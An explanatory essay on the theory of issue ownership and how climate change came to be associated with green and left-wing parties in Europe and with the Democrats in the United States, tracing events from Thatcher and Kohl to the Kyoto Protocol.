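# How Climate Change Became an Issue of the Left, and Whether That Drove Conservatives Away

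## What does it mean for a party to own an issue?

Voters in many countries connect climate change with green and left-wing parties, and Americans connect it with the Democratic Party. A common explanation for conservative doubt about climate science and opposition to climate policy is that the left took up the cause first, so it came to look like the left's, and conservatives turned against it as a result. Political scientists call the link in voters' minds between an issue and one party *issue ownership*. They have studied it since the early 1980s, mostly on subjects other than climate.

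In *Partisan Priorities*, Egan (2013) found that Americans consistently trust Republicans more on crime and national security, and Democrats more on education and the environment. Warner's *Governing Party Issue Ownership and How Citizens Assess Conditions* describes much the same division in 2026. Egan traces Republican ownership of taxes to the 1970s, when Republican politicians joined forces with activists who wanted lower taxes. Between 1981 and 2003 the party led four overhauls of the tax code that cut income tax rates, and in surveys from 1981 to 2012 Americans consistently rated it better able to handle taxes than the Democrats. When Democratic president Bill Clinton tried to cut taxes for families with children in the mid-1990s, the Republican lead hardly changed.

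The British political scientists Ian Budge and Dennis Farlie introduced the term in 1983, in a study of elections in 23 democracies. They argued that parties compete by emphasising different issues, rather than by taking opposing positions on the same questions so that each voter picks the nearest party. In *Postwar Issues in 23 Democracies*, Budge (1992) reported that he and his colleagues found little direct confrontation in election programmes, where only about a tenth of the sentences mentioned another party. Parties mostly wrote about the problems they wanted voters to worry about, such as social services on the left and law and order on the right. They seemed to assume that voters saw one obvious course of action in each area and knew which party would take it. On this view, the party whose issues dominate the campaign wins the election. Budge also thought that a party cannot easily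 shed its issues, because its history and its record in office tie it to them.

Petrocik (1996), in *Issue Ownership in Presidential Elections, with a 1980 Case-Study*, defined ownership as a reputation for being better able to handle a problem. A party earns this reputation through a long history of attention to the problem, which persuades voters that the party is sincere and committed to doing something about it. Petrocik applied the idea to American presidential elections from 1960 to 1992 and found that candidates stressed different problems and that election results varied with the problems that concerned voters.

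That leaves open whether voters are rewarding good policies, good results or effort. Egan tested all three and found support only for effort. Conditions did not detectably improve on a party's own issues when it held power, and voters did not especially like its policies on them. But the parties did pass major laws and spend money on the issues they owned. A party can therefore lose an issue by giving it less priority than its rival does, even if it hasn't failed at it.

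### Association and competence

Petrocik's definition combines two kinds of ownership, and a party can have one without the other. Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch (2012) distinguished them in *The Associative Dimension of Issue Ownership*. *Associative ownership* means that voters think of a party first when the issue comes up, whether or not they approve of the party. *Competence ownership* means that voters think the party would handle the issue best. As van der Brug (2017) points out in *Issue Ownership*, someone who is disgusted by a radical-right party would probably still agree that immigration matters a great deal to it.

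Walgrave, Lefevere and Tresch measured both association and competence in a web panel of 6,624 Flemish voters around the 2009 Belgian elections. For association, they asked which party came to mind for each issue, and told respondents it need not be the one whose position they preferred. For competence, they had respondents score every party from 0 to 10 on how well suited it was to deal with the issue, and counted the top scorer as the owner, allowing ties. On the environment, 95% thought of the Greens, but only 59% gave them the top score, while 35% gave it to the Liberals and 28% to the Christian Democrats. The panel was not representative, but in a representative survey from the same year, 87% of Flemish voters and 85% of Walloons also named the Greens.

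The two measures differed just as much in how closely they tracked people's liking for the party. Competence had a correlation of 0.68 with a favourable view of the party (1 would be a perfect correlation), while association had a correlation of only 0.05. Association made people more likely to vote for a party only if they thought the issue was important, and by a few percentage points at most.

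An invented example shows what this could look like for climate change. A survey covers 1,000 voters in a country with three parties, and 400 of them vote Conservative. The figures are percentages.

| Party | Comes to mind first (all voters) | Would handle it best (all voters) | Comes to mind first (Conservative voters) | Would handle it best (Conservative voters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 80 | 30 | 80 | 10 |
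| Labour | 9 | 28 | 8 | 12 |
| Conservatives | 4 | 30 | 5 | 65 |
| None or don't know | 7 | 12 | 7 | 13 |

The Greens have associative ownership of climate change by a wide margin, and Conservative voters associate them with the issue as readily as other voters do. No party has competence ownership, largely because most Conservative voters trust their own party. These figures don't show whether Conservative voters accept that the climate is warming or want emissions to fall.

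Surveys rarely measure both kinds of ownership. Walgrave, Tresch and Lefevere (2015), in *The Conceptualisation and Measurement of Issue Ownership*, reviewed 35 studies and found that the survey questions were nearly always about competence. The standard American wording asks which party people trust to do a better job of handling an issue. Answers also reflect party loyalty and agreement with a party's policies, so a Republican who prefers Republicans on climate may be expressing little more than loyalty to his party. The three researchers also expect the two kinds of ownership to overlap strongly in a two-party system, which would make them harder to tell apart in the United States, where much of the argument about climate has taken place.

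### Shared goals and disputed ones

Whether a party's ownership of an issue should alienate anyone depends on the kind of issue. *Spatial Models of Party Competition* (Stokes, 1963) distinguishes two kinds. On a *valence issue*, such as reducing corruption, nearly everyone shares the goal, and parties compete over who will deliver it. On a *position issue*, such as abortion, parties and voters are divided over the goal itself.

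Voters can concede a valence issue to a rival party and still share its goal. Gallup asked Americans 65 times between 1947 and 2010 whether their federal income tax was too high, and Egan reports that a majority nearly always said yes. The Republicans' capture of the tax issue did not make Democratic voters keen on higher taxes. Similarly, the Democrats own health care, yet in all 27 rounds of a national survey between 1973 and 2010, most Americans said that the country spent too little on improving and protecting health. Egan counts the environment among these "consensus issues". He argues that ownership means little on divisive issues like abortion or guns, where no stance can improve a party's standing with everybody. People do reject the other party's goal on those issues, but their opposition does not depend on that party owning the issue.

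If climate change had remained a pure valence issue, then, left-wing ownership should have lost conservative parties some votes without turning conservatives away from the climate cause. But almost any position issue looks like a valence issue if one describes the goal vaguely enough. Van der Brug observes that everyone prefers a clean environment to a polluted one, but that the real debate is about whether to have it at the expense of economic growth.

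A valence issue can therefore become a position issue when parties start to argue about how to reach a goal they share. Climate policy involves taxes, regulation and subsidies, on which parties already have commitments. Carter and Little (2021) note in *Party competition on climate policy* that a party that opposes new taxes is unlikely to propose a carbon tax. This holds whatever its leaders think of the science. Ownership may speed the change. Egan found that a party's activists are especially rigid on the issues it owns, and that its lawmakers respond less to public opinion on those issues. The party that owns an issue may thus tie a popular goal to a remedy that the other side dislikes. The dispute can then spread from the remedy to the problem, until the parties disagree about whether the problem exists.

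This has gone further in some places than in others. Students of European politics long treated the environment as a standard example of a valence issue. The Manifesto Project, a database that codes the content of party programmes, has opposing categories for immigration but no category for policies that favour environmental damage. In the United States and Australia, parties have fought openly over climate policy. Carter and Little conclude that researchers should find out in each case how much parties stress the issue and how much they disagree about it, since both vary between countries, over time and from one climate policy to another.

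### Party cues and backlash

Party ownership of an issue could repel people who would otherwise share the goal. The usual explanation involves the *party cue*, a signal of where a party or its leaders stand, which voters use to form their own view. Few people have time to study climate science and policy, and a cue saves them the work. An *in-party cue* comes from the voter's own side, as when a Republican voter hears a Republican senator call global warming urgent, or call it a hoax, and moves towards the senator's view. An *out-party cue* comes from the opposing side. It may persuade the voter, leave her unmoved, or cause *backlash*, in which she moves away from a position because the opposing side holds it.

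Associative ownership could make backlash more likely because the issue reminds people of the party. A conservative who reads a scientist's report on warming might think of the Greens or the Democrats even though the report mentions neither, and a neutral message would then work like a cue from the opposing party. *Left-coding*, the process by which holding a view comes to mark a person as belonging to the political left, would add a social risk, because a conservative who accepts the science could look like a member of the other camp. This is plausible, but the Belgian surveys do not establish it. They measured how association affects votes, not whether it changes people's views on the issue itself.

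Polls alone will not settle the question either. Suppose that 60% of left-wing voters and 50% of conservatives call climate change a serious problem, and that ten years later the figures are 80% and 50%. The *party gap*, the difference in percentage points between two parties' supporters on a survey question, has grown from 10 to 30 points, although conservative opinion has not changed. The gap would also be 30 points if conservatives had dropped from 50% to 30% while the left stayed at 60%. Even that drop might not be backlash. Conservative voters may have followed their own leaders or objected to a proposed tax. Some worried conservatives may also have left the party, which would lower the percentage among the remaining supporters even if nobody had changed their mind.

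### The claim in three steps

With these terms, the claim that left-wing ownership drove conservatives away from climate change comes down to three statements:

1. Voters came to associate climate change with the left before conservatives turned away from it.
2. The association itself moved conservatives away.
3. Without the association, conservatives would have stayed.

If the left came to own climate change before conservatives turned away from it, there should be a period when news coverage and voters already associated the issue with left-wing parties but conservative voters were still about as concerned as everyone else. Evidence that conservative doubt came before this association, or that conservative parties stopped discussing the issue first, would count against that order. Parties come to own issues by giving them priority, so the left may have come to own climate change because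 its rivals had dropped it. Ownership would then be a result of the conservative retreat. The association is hard to date because hardly any surveys before the 2000s asked which parties people associated with an issue. Researchers can count how often parties and newspapers discussed climate change, but Walgrave and colleagues warn that a party's attention to an issue is a cause or a consequence of ownership and should not be used to measure it.

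Showing which came first would not show that one caused the other. If the association itself drove conservatives away, they should respond worse to a climate message that carries a left-wing party's name than to the same message without it. Experiments can test this directly. Outside the laboratory, the strongest evidence would be conservative voters moving away after left-wing leaders took up the issue but before their own leaders changed position. If conservatives ignored cues from the other party and shifted only after cues from their own, that would count against the claim. Egan found that most issues had the same owner in the 2000s as in the 1970s. If the Democrats owned the environment throughout, ownership alone cannot explain why Republican opinion changed partway through. Something else must have changed, perhaps the strength of the association or of Republicans' dislike of Democrats.

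The claim that conservatives would otherwise have stayed is the hardest to test, because nobody can rerun the past with a different party in the lead, so the evidence has to come from comparisons. If the claim is right, conservative voters should accept the science and support action at close to the rate of other voters in places where conservative parties have championed climate policy or no party has owned it. Equally deep conservative doubt in those places would count against the claim. So would conservatives rejecting the same remedy when a conservative proposes it, which would suggest *solution aversion*, or doubting that a problem exists because one dislikes the proposed remedy. Solution aversion could arise whoever led the cause. Backlash could also be real and still make little difference in the end, if dislike of taxes and regulation, or pressure from carbon-intensive industries,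 would have moved the same people a few years later.

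## How did green and left parties in Europe come to own climate change?

At the start of the 1980s few European politicians saw much to gain from environmental issues, which were still open to any party that wanted them. In 1981 Günter Hartkopf, the West German state secretary responsible for the environment, complained that nobody could yet make a party career by standing up for it. His complaint appears in Bündnis 90/Die Grünen's *Zeiten ändern sich. Wir ändern sie mit*, the German Green party's history of its first 40 years. West Germany's large parties had clashed over pollution before. As Milder (2024) recounts in *Everybody Talks About the Weather*, the Social Democrat Willy Brandt promised in 1961 to make the sky over the industrial Ruhr blue again. A spokesman for the conservative Christian Democrats (CDU) called this "a sure recipe for state bankruptcy".

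Climate change became a prominent political issue in the late 1980s, and two conservative governments helped to make it one.

### Thatcher and Kohl

Margaret Thatcher, Britain's Conservative prime minister, had worked as a research chemist before she entered politics. In her *Speech to the Royal Society (climate change)* in September 1988, she told the country's academy of science that humanity might have "unwittingly begun a massive experiment with the system of this planet itself". She listed carbon dioxide, methane and chlorofluorocarbons as causes of a possible "global heat trap", and warned that melting ice could raise sea levels by several feet over the next century. No television crews attended the speech.

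She then presented the environment to her own party as a Conservative cause. In her *Speech to Conservative Party Conference* (1988) that October, she called Conservatives the earth's "guardians and trustees for generations to come" and reminded delegates that a Conservative government had passed the Clean Air Act of 1956. According to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *MT's private files for 1988*, she wrote this part of the speech by hand and tried to tie the environment to Conservative values such as family and dislike of waste. In Petrocik's terms, she was claiming a reputation for her party by pointing to its record.

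In her November 1989 *Speech to United Nations General Assembly (Global Environment)*, Margaret Thatcher asked governments to agree a convention on climate change by 1992 and to follow it with binding protocols, including targets for greenhouse gases. In a 1990 speech published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation, she welcomed the first report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' scientific panel, as "an authoritative early warning system".

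Her remedies were conservative. At the United Nations she defended multinational companies and economic growth, and recommended nuclear power "despite the attitude of so-called greens". Her government also limited what she could propose. The second draft of the Royal Society speech suggested a worldwide levy on fuel prices, but the line was cut after Nigel Lawson, her finance minister, demanded its removal and the Treasury called such ideas "contrary to Government policy, and political dynamite". The Margaret Thatcher Foundation adds that many on the right disliked even the phrase "sustainable development", which they saw as disguised socialism. The Center for Climate & Security (2013), an American research institute, notes that British policy did not always match her words and that her public views changed later in life.

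In West Germany, every party in parliament took part in the first steps. In 1987, while the Christian Democrat Helmut Kohl was chancellor, the Bundestag, the lower house, set up an inquiry commission on protecting the atmosphere. The commission's first report, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Erster Zwischenbericht der Enquete-Kommission Vorsorge zum Schutz der Erdatmosphäre* (1988), lists eleven members of parliament and nine outside experts. Five of the politicians, including the chairman, Bernd Schmidbauer, were from the Christian Democrats or their Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union (CSU). The others were four Social Democrats, a Free Democrat and a Green. Schmidbauer wrote that the members had started from conflicting positions but worked towards joint statements. The commission proposed an international convention to protect the atmosphere a year before Thatcher asked the United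 Nations for one on climate.

Kohl's cabinet adopted a non-binding target on 13 June 1990, when it told a working group of ministries to plan around a 25% cut in carbon dioxide emissions from 1987 levels by 2005. On 7 November, after reunification, it kept that figure for the west of the country and asked for a clearly larger percentage cut in the east. Kohl described the goal in January 1991 as a cut of 25 to 30%. The government's progress report, the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschluß der Bundesregierung zur Reduzierung der energiebedingten CO2-Emissionen in der Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (1992), also supports a tax on carbon dioxide and energy across the European Community, on condition that member states keep the revenue. Kohl's conservative-led government thus endorsed the kind of tax that Lawson had struck from Thatcher's speech.

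Green parties already existed in both countries when Thatcher and Kohl took up the climate, and this evidently did not deter them. The British Greens' greatest success came nine months after Thatcher's Royal Society speech, so she was not reacting to it. They won 14.9% of the British vote in the European election of June 1989, but never more than 3.8% in general elections up to 2017. Thompson (2019), in *Who Owns the Environment?*, a report for the polling company Ipsos, notes that concern about pollution and the environment peaked in July 1989, when 35% of Britons named it among the country's most important issues.

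### From nuclear power to the weather

The German Greens formed around causes other than climate change. Delegates from the women's, peace and environmental movements founded the party in Karlsruhe in January 1980, together with veterans of the 1968 student protests and some communists. The party, now called Bündnis 90/Die Grünen, sums up its first aims as an end to nuclear power, environmental protection and equal rights. In 1981 a protest against nuclear power drew 100,000 people to Brokdorf, the site of a planned reactor. That October 300,000 people demonstrated in Bonn against new nuclear missiles, and Petra Kelly, one of the Greens' leaders, spoke to them.

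The founders of the German Greens also included Herbert Gruhl, a former Christian Democratic member of the Bundestag. His book *Ein Planet wird geplündert* ("A Planet Is Plundered") had sold 400,000 copies and called for a change of course on ecology. But he and other ecological conservatives left the party in 1981 during its first factional fights. The Greens had therefore lost much of their conservative wing several years before climate change became an election issue. This split may partly explain why climate change became associated with the left in Germany, because the Greens were already a party of the left when they took up the issue.

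The West German Greens won 1.5% of the national vote in 1980, 5.6% in 1983 and 8.3% in 1987, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Wahlbeteiligung und Stimmenanteile bei Bundestagswahlen von 1949*. The Social Democrats had the most to fear from them. In 1980 many Green sympathisers voted for the Social Democrats to keep the conservative Franz Josef Strauß from becoming chancellor.

The western Greens centred their campaign for the December 1990 election, the first after reunification, on climate change. Their posters read "Everybody talks about Germany. We're talking about the weather", and listed the greenhouse effect alongside the ozone hole, smog, storms and acid rain. Candidates toured the country in a chartered train called the "Ultimate Climate Express". Voters were more interested in reunification. The Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung's *Ergebnis der Bundestagswahl 1990*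 (2020) gives the Greens 4.8% in the west, just below the 5% needed to enter parliament, so they lost all 44 of their seats. In the east, where the threshold applied separately, Greens and their allies, who had not used the weather slogan, won 6.2% and eight seats.

This failure fits Budge and Farlie's theory that a party gains from its issues only when they dominate the campaign. It doesn't show whether Germans already connected climate change with the Greens, since they may have done so but cared more about reunification. Kohl's government had also updated its emissions target less than four weeks before the vote, so voters worried about the climate did not have to choose the Greens. Milder suggests that the campaign still helped make climate change a matter of national interest in the long run. That may be so, but growing scientific concern could have had the same effect without it.

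The German Greens recovered quickly. The Independent reported that they doubled their 1990 share of the vote at the 1994 European election, and they governed Germany with the Social Democrats from 1998 to 2005. By then Thatcher had long been out of office, and the British Conservatives had other priorities.

### Ignore, adopt or oppose

In *Competition Between Unequals* (2005), Bonnie Meguid studied how established parties in western Europe dealt with green and radical-right parties. She set out three ways a large party can respond when a small one wins votes with a new issue. Earlier theories assumed that parties compete by moving closer to or further from one another's positions. Meguid argued that a large party's response also changes how important voters think the issue is and which party they think owns it.

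A large party can *ignore* a small party's issue, which suggests to voters that it hardly matters. The small party still owns the issue but gets few votes from it. If the large party *adopts* a similar position, voters care more about the issue, but the small party is no longer the only one offering to deal with it. Voters may prefer the larger party because it is more likely to govern. If the large party *opposes* the small one, the dispute draws attention to the issue and confirms the small party's ownership of it.

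A large party can therefore strengthen a rival's ownership of an issue on purpose. Suppose the Greens take most of their votes from the Social Democrats. A conservative party that attacks the Greens on climate makes the issue more prominent, and some left-wing voters who care about it may move from the Social Democrats to the Greens. The conservatives lose few votes, and their main opponent loses more. But conservative supporters also learn from the attack that the other side wants climate action.

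Thatcher and Kohl adopted the issue when it was new, but the CSU took the opposite approach before the German election of 1998. The *CSU Bundestag Election Poster* (1998), in German History in Documents and Images, warned that "Those who vote red get green", red being the colour of the Social Democrats. This was not quite the manoeuvre Meguid described, since the CSU hoped to frighten voters away from the Social Democrats rather than push them towards the Greens, but it still presented green policy as belonging to the left. At the same time, several leading Christian Democrats, including Angela Merkel, the environment minister, were willing to discuss an environmental tax on energy.

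British Conservatives changed course twice. Carter and Little describe how the Labour government elected in 1997 set a goal of cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 20% by 2010 and introduced a levy on energy use by large businesses. Protests against fuel prices in 2000 briefly lifted the Conservatives in the polls. In 2001 they promised to abolish the levy and cut petrol tax by 6p a litre, and in 2005 they promised to end Labour's "war on the motorist". Throughout these years they accepted climate science and supported Britain's international emissions target, but disagreed with Labour about taxes, roads and spending. David Cameron, who became leader in December 2005, took up climate change to improve the party's image with young voters and women. All three large parties then competed to look greenest and backed the Climate Change Act of 2008, which wrote emissions targets into law.

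Labour did most to advance climate policy in Britain after Thatcher, while the Greens had almost no national power. The Conservatives' retreat began over the cost of particular measures, much as Lawson's objection had in 1988. Cameron's about-turn suggests that a Conservative leader could adopt the issue despite its links with Labour and the Greens. He may have found it useful because voters didn't expect it from a Conservative.

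### How green parties change what others talk about

Because a few well-known cases cannot show what parties usually do, researchers have compared the election programmes of many parties, using the Manifesto Project's count of sentences that favour environmental protection. The count does not separate climate change from other environmental issues.

*Going Green* (Spoon, Hobolt and de Vries, 2014) studied 19 western European countries from 1980 to 2010. It argued that an established party's response to the Greens depends on how many of its votes they threaten to take and whether political and economic conditions make the environment a likely vote winner. On this account, left-wing parties should usually be quicker to adopt green issues, because their voters are the most likely to defect. That would help explain why climate change became associated with the wider left as well as with green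 parties.

Tarik Abou-Chadi came to a different conclusion in *Niche Party Success and Mainstream Party Policy Shifts* (2016). He reasoned that any party that talks about the environment reminds voters of the Greens, who own the issue. He therefore expected established parties to say less about the environment after the Greens did well, and found that they did. Radical-right success, by contrast, led established parties to put more emphasis on restricting immigration.

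Curini and Pinto (2025), in *Spatial contagion and party competition on environmental issue salience*, examined whether parties copy one another. They used data from about 130 elections in 28 European countries between 2002 and 2021, along with surveys in which people named the two most important issues facing their country. Green parties gave an average of 14.6% of their programmes to environmental protection, compared with 4.4% for other parties.

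They then split the elections into those with and without a green party, and looked at how the other parties behaved. The table compares their estimates. The first row shows how many percentage points a party added to the environmental share of its programme for each extra percentage point of the public that named the environment as a top issue. The second shows how much it added for each extra point in the environmental share of one rival's programme. Standard errors, which measure the uncertainty of each estimate, are in brackets.

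| Response of parties other than the Greens | No green party competing | Green party competing |
|---|---|---|
| To public concern | 0.105 (0.044) | 0.061 (0.033) |
| To one rival's emphasis | 0.047 (0.010) | 0.008 (0.013) |

These small effects add up because public concern varies a lot and parties react to each other. One party responds to voters, its rivals copy it, and the first party then responds to them. Where there was no green party, a typical large rise in concern (7.7 percentage points) went with a 1.1-point increase in the space that parties gave to the environment. That increase is a quarter of the average space that parties other than the Greens gave to it. About 0.8 points came from parties responding directly to voters and 0.3 from parties copying each other. Where a green party competed, this copying almost disappeared.

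Curini and Pinto conclude that other parties hold back from campaigning on the environment because it would mostly help the Greens. Their evidence is stronger for copying than for the response to voters, where the difference between the two estimates could be due to chance. Countries with and without green parties also differ in other ways that may affect how parties campaign. The size of the green vote had no clear effect, which fits neither the idea that Green success makes other parties talk more about the environment nor Abou-Chadi's finding that it makes them talk less. The safest reading of the three studies is that Green competition gives a large party less reason to talk about the environment unless the Greens are taking its voters.

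If so, ownership can sustain itself. The Greens stress the environment, their rivals see little to gain from doing the same, and voters keep hearing about it mainly from the Greens. Conservative parties could stop talking about climate change for this reason without being hostile to climate policy.

Curini and Pinto found that right-wing parties wrote significantly less about the environment than left-wing parties did in elections where no green party competed, but found no significant difference where one did. If green ownership of the issue drove away the right in particular, the difference should have been larger where a green party competed. Instead, left-wing and right-wing parties seem to have held back to a similar degree. This result covers how much space parties gave to the environment, but not what they proposed to do about it or anything about their voters.

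### Who voters name as the owner

Voters can change their minds about which party owns the issue faster than the parties' long histories would suggest. In Sweden, Ipsos regularly asked which party had the best policy on the environment and climate. Thompson reports that 58% named the Greens in June 2013 and 8% named the Centre Party, a centre-right party with rural roots. Five years later the Greens had fallen to 26% and the Centre Party had risen to 17%, cutting the Greens' lead from 50 points to 9. Concern about climate change had not faded during the decade, but the Greens had joined a coalition government in 2014, and voters could now judge them on their record in office.

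The Swedish question measures competence ownership, the less stable kind. Many Swedes who no longer thought the Greens had the best policy may still have thought of them first when the climate came up, as many Flemish voters did in the Belgian surveys.

In Norway's 2021 election, the Greens' lead in ownership of climate change did not bring them lasting gains. The IPCC published a major report during the campaign, and climate change became more important to voters. Hesstvedt and Thesen, in *Blessing or Curse?*, followed about 15,000 people through five rounds of interviews. The Greens had the best ratings on the issue, and their support rose just after the report came out but fell again before election day. The Socialist Left Party and the Liberals, a party on the Norwegian right, had lower ratings but kept the support they gained. Hesstvedt and Thesen think the Greens suffered from being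 a niche party, one that voters identify with a narrow set of concerns.

Votes for green parties are therefore a poor guide to who owns the issue. In Britain, Thompson found no statistically significant relationship between concern about the environment and support for the Greens. In Germany, the Greens gained only half a percentage point in 2017, to 8.9%, although worry about climate change had been rising. Small parties also lose supporters to larger ones that promise to deal with the same problem.

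Those larger parties are often on the left. In Spain, where there was no strong green party, people associated climate policy most with Unidos Podemos, a left-wing alliance. Many voters also see the Greens as left-wing. When Ipsos asked French people to place the country's Green party on a scale from 0 on the left to 10 on the right, 38% put it at 2 or 3, and almost the same proportion put the Socialists there. In 2015 British Green and Labour supporters placed themselves at nearly the same point on the left-right spectrum. The Swedish Centre Party and the Norwegian Liberals show that parties on the right can compete for the issue, but both are much smaller than the main conservative parties in their countries.

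## How did climate change become a Democratic issue in the United States?

Environmentalists in western Europe could vote for green parties, but the United States never had an influential one because its electoral system discourages new parties. Karol (2018), in *Party Polarization on Environmental Issues*, notes that the American Greens mattered in only one presidential election, in 2000, when they affected the result in Florida. American environmentalists who wanted new laws had to work with Republicans, Democrats or both.

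At first, environmentalists could work with both parties. Richard Nixon, a Republican, signed major environmental laws in the early 1970s and proposed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). He was probably responding to public opinion more than acting on conviction, since he later criticised environmentalists. But Egan found that Americans have consistently trusted the Democrats more on the environment, so climate change was likely to become a Democratic issue if either party took it up.

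Neither party had made climate change its issue by the end of the 1970s. The American Institute of Physics' *Government* (2026), a history of the U.S. government's dealings with climate science, describes how Jimmy Carter, the Democratic president from 1977 to 1981, planned to replace imported oil with coal and synthetic fuels, which would have increased carbon dioxide emissions. His energy secretary, James Schlesinger, openly doubted global warming. Other officials avoided the subject in public for fear of causing panic. Some of the people most worried about carbon dioxide, such as the physicist Alvin Weinberg, wanted more nuclear power, which many environmentalists opposed.

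### Reagan's cuts and Gore's hearings

Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981 with the support of conservatives who rejected nearly every environmental concern, including global warming. They saw these concerns as complaints from liberals who hated business and as a pretext for government regulation. His administration planned to cut research on carbon dioxide. After the New York Times covered a study by James Hansen, a NASA scientist who had found that the world was warming, on its front page, the Department of Energy withdrew money it had promised him, and he had to lay off five people.

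Al Gore, then a Democratic congressman, led hearings against the cuts. As a student at Harvard in 1968, he had heard lectures by the oceanographer Roger Revelle, who showed the class eight years of measurements in which carbon dioxide was rising. The hearings got modest press coverage, but it embarrassed the Reagan administration enough to prevent the worst of the cuts. Gore probably also saw a political opportunity, because the environment was one of the few subjects on which Reagan's policies disturbed a large majority of voters. The American Institute of Physics concludes that the fight strengthened the ties between leading climate scientists, environmentalists and Democratic politicians.

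Reagan's officials turned against climate research before Gore defended it, so Gore's leadership cannot explain their hostility. They already associated environmentalism with liberals, which may have contributed. But they also disliked regulation, and it is hard to separate the two motives.

Two disputes in 1983 widened the division. The National Academy of Sciences and the EPA published reports on the greenhouse effect within three days of each other. They drew on much the same science, but the Academy's panel was reassuring, while the EPA warned of possible catastrophe. Reagan's officials attacked the EPA report as political, although it came from their own government. That year Carl Sagan and other scientists announced calculations suggesting that a nuclear war could cool the planet for years, and used them to attack Reagan's refusal to reduce the nuclear arsenal. Gore called Sagan to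 a hearing in 1984, knowing that a famous astronomer would attract television cameras.

Reagan's government became less hostile to environmentalism after the movement's most committed opponents left office. In 1987 it signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty restricting the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Reagan called the treaty "a monumental achievement", and the Senate approved it unanimously. In *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship*, written for AI Impacts, a research group that mainly studies artificial intelligence, Jeffrey Heninger considers the treaty the clearest example of conservative leaders supporting environmental regulation. But ozone was an easier problem than climate change. The danger seemed immediate, and manufacturers had found that they could switch to other chemicals at a profit, while coal and oil companies had no similar alternative.

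Heninger also points out that Reagan's government was the main architect of the IPCC, which governments set up in 1988. According to the American Institute of Physics, officials who doubted global warming dreaded another treaty with mandatory targets. They distrusted independent committees of scientists and welcomed a slow process under government supervision. Officials who took warming seriously agreed because they thought nothing practical could happen unless governments were involved. The creation of the IPCC is therefore weak evidence that Republicans were willing to limit emissions.

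### The "White House effect"

The summer of 1988 brought record heat, forest fires and a drought so severe that barges could barely use the Mississippi. Hansen testified in Congress and told reporters that the greenhouse effect had arrived. Many other climate scientists thought the evidence was not yet that strong, and a few rebuked him publicly. But the news media covered predictions of global warming extensively for the first time. Members of Congress, who had introduced hardly any climate bills since 1978, introduced a record number later that year.

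Environmental groups had paid only occasional attention to global warming, but now they made it a main cause. Groups that wanted to protect tropical forests, reduce air pollution or save energy could argue that their proposals would cut carbon dioxide. Timothy Wirth, a Democratic senator from Colorado, said supporters of energy conservation should "ride the global warming issue", and that they would be doing the right thing even if the theory was wrong. Remarks like this gave conservatives reason to suspect that Democrats were using climate change to promote policies they already wanted.

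In that year's presidential election, Reagan's vice-president, George H. W. Bush, ran as the Republican candidate and promised to use the "White House effect" against the greenhouse effect. He also sailed around Boston Harbor and accused his opponent, Governor Michael Dukakis of Massachusetts, of neglecting its pollution. Bush was treating the environment as a valence issue and claiming he would do more about it than Dukakis.

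Environmentalists didn't believe Bush. The Christian Science Monitor's *Where the Candidates Stand on the Environment*, published that October, reported that the League of Conservation Voters, which rates politicians on their environmental records, had endorsed Dukakis. Critics pointed out that Bush had chaired a task force that relaxed, or tried to relax, rules on hazardous waste, wetlands and lead in petrol.

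As president, Bush backed a large programme of climate research, which Congress wrote into law in 1990, but he did little to limit emissions. His chief of staff, John Sununu, a former professor of mechanical engineering, was convinced he could prove global warming an illusion and suppressed discussion of it throughout the administration. A White House memo, released by accident, suggested answering public concern by raising "the many uncertainties". The American Institute of Physics quotes a historian who holds Sununu responsible for making climate change a partisan issue.

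Congressional hearings changed at about the same time. Most scientists who testified in the 1980s had agreed that warming was a growing threat. From about 1990, Republicans invited witnesses who denied that it would be serious for many decades, if ever, mostly the same half-dozen or so people year after year. Fossil fuel and manufacturing companies had also begun to organise against climate policy in 1989, so Sununu was not the only influence on the party.

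Republicans could still support a climate treaty in 1992. Governments meeting in Rio de Janeiro adopted a convention that aimed to return industrial countries' emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Sununu had left the White House by then, and Bush's administration supported the convention. The Senate approved it without recording individual votes, which it usually does only when the result is not in doubt. But the convention set no binding limits, so senators could support it without accepting a tax or a regulation.

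Later that year the presidential campaign tied the issue to Gore personally. Bill Clinton's running mate was Gore, a senator who had published *Earth in the Balance*, a book about the global environment. Bush mocked him as "Ozone Man", even though Bush had been vice-president when the United States signed the ozone treaty. The jibe gave Republican voters a cue from their own party's president, but it also reminded them that the environment was Gore's cause. A Republican who became less worried about climate change after hearing it might have been following Bush or reacting against Gore.

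### The energy tax and Kyoto

In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a tax on the energy content of fuels, measured in British thermal units (BTUs). It wanted the revenue to reduce the budget deficit, and Gore also saw the tax as a way to save energy. The proposal exempted solar, wind and geothermal power but covered nuclear and hydroelectric power, which release hardly any carbon dioxide, so it was not a carbon tax, although people sometimes remember it as one.

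Industries lobbied for their own exemptions. Each exemption the administration granted encouraged other industries to ask for one and reduced what the tax could achieve, without winning it more support in Congress. Environmental groups lost enthusiasm. The bill narrowly passed the House with reluctant Democratic support but died in the Senate, and Congress settled for a much weaker tax on petrol.

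Many House Democrats had voted for an unpopular energy tax that never took effect. In the 1994 elections, Republicans won control of the House for the first time in 40 years. The tax contributed to their victory, but so did a gun lobby angry about a ban on assault weapons and a national campaign led by Republican Newt Gingrich. Democrats remembered how the tax had hurt them, and members of Congress introduced almost no climate bills in the mid-1990s. Republicans learned that opposing an energy tax could win votes. The episode is at least as consistent with opposition to the tax itself as with opposition to the party that proposed it.

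Before governments met in Kyoto in 1997 to negotiate binding limits on emissions, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution sponsored by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. It declared that the Senate would reject any treaty that limited emissions from developed countries but not developing ones. Gore flew to Kyoto and helped save the talks when they were close to collapse, but the resulting Kyoto Protocol set no limits for developing countries. The Clinton administration signed it but never submitted it to the Senate, where it would have needed a two-thirds majority. Heninger is unsure whether the Senate left the negotiators too little room or the administration ignored the Senate's advice.

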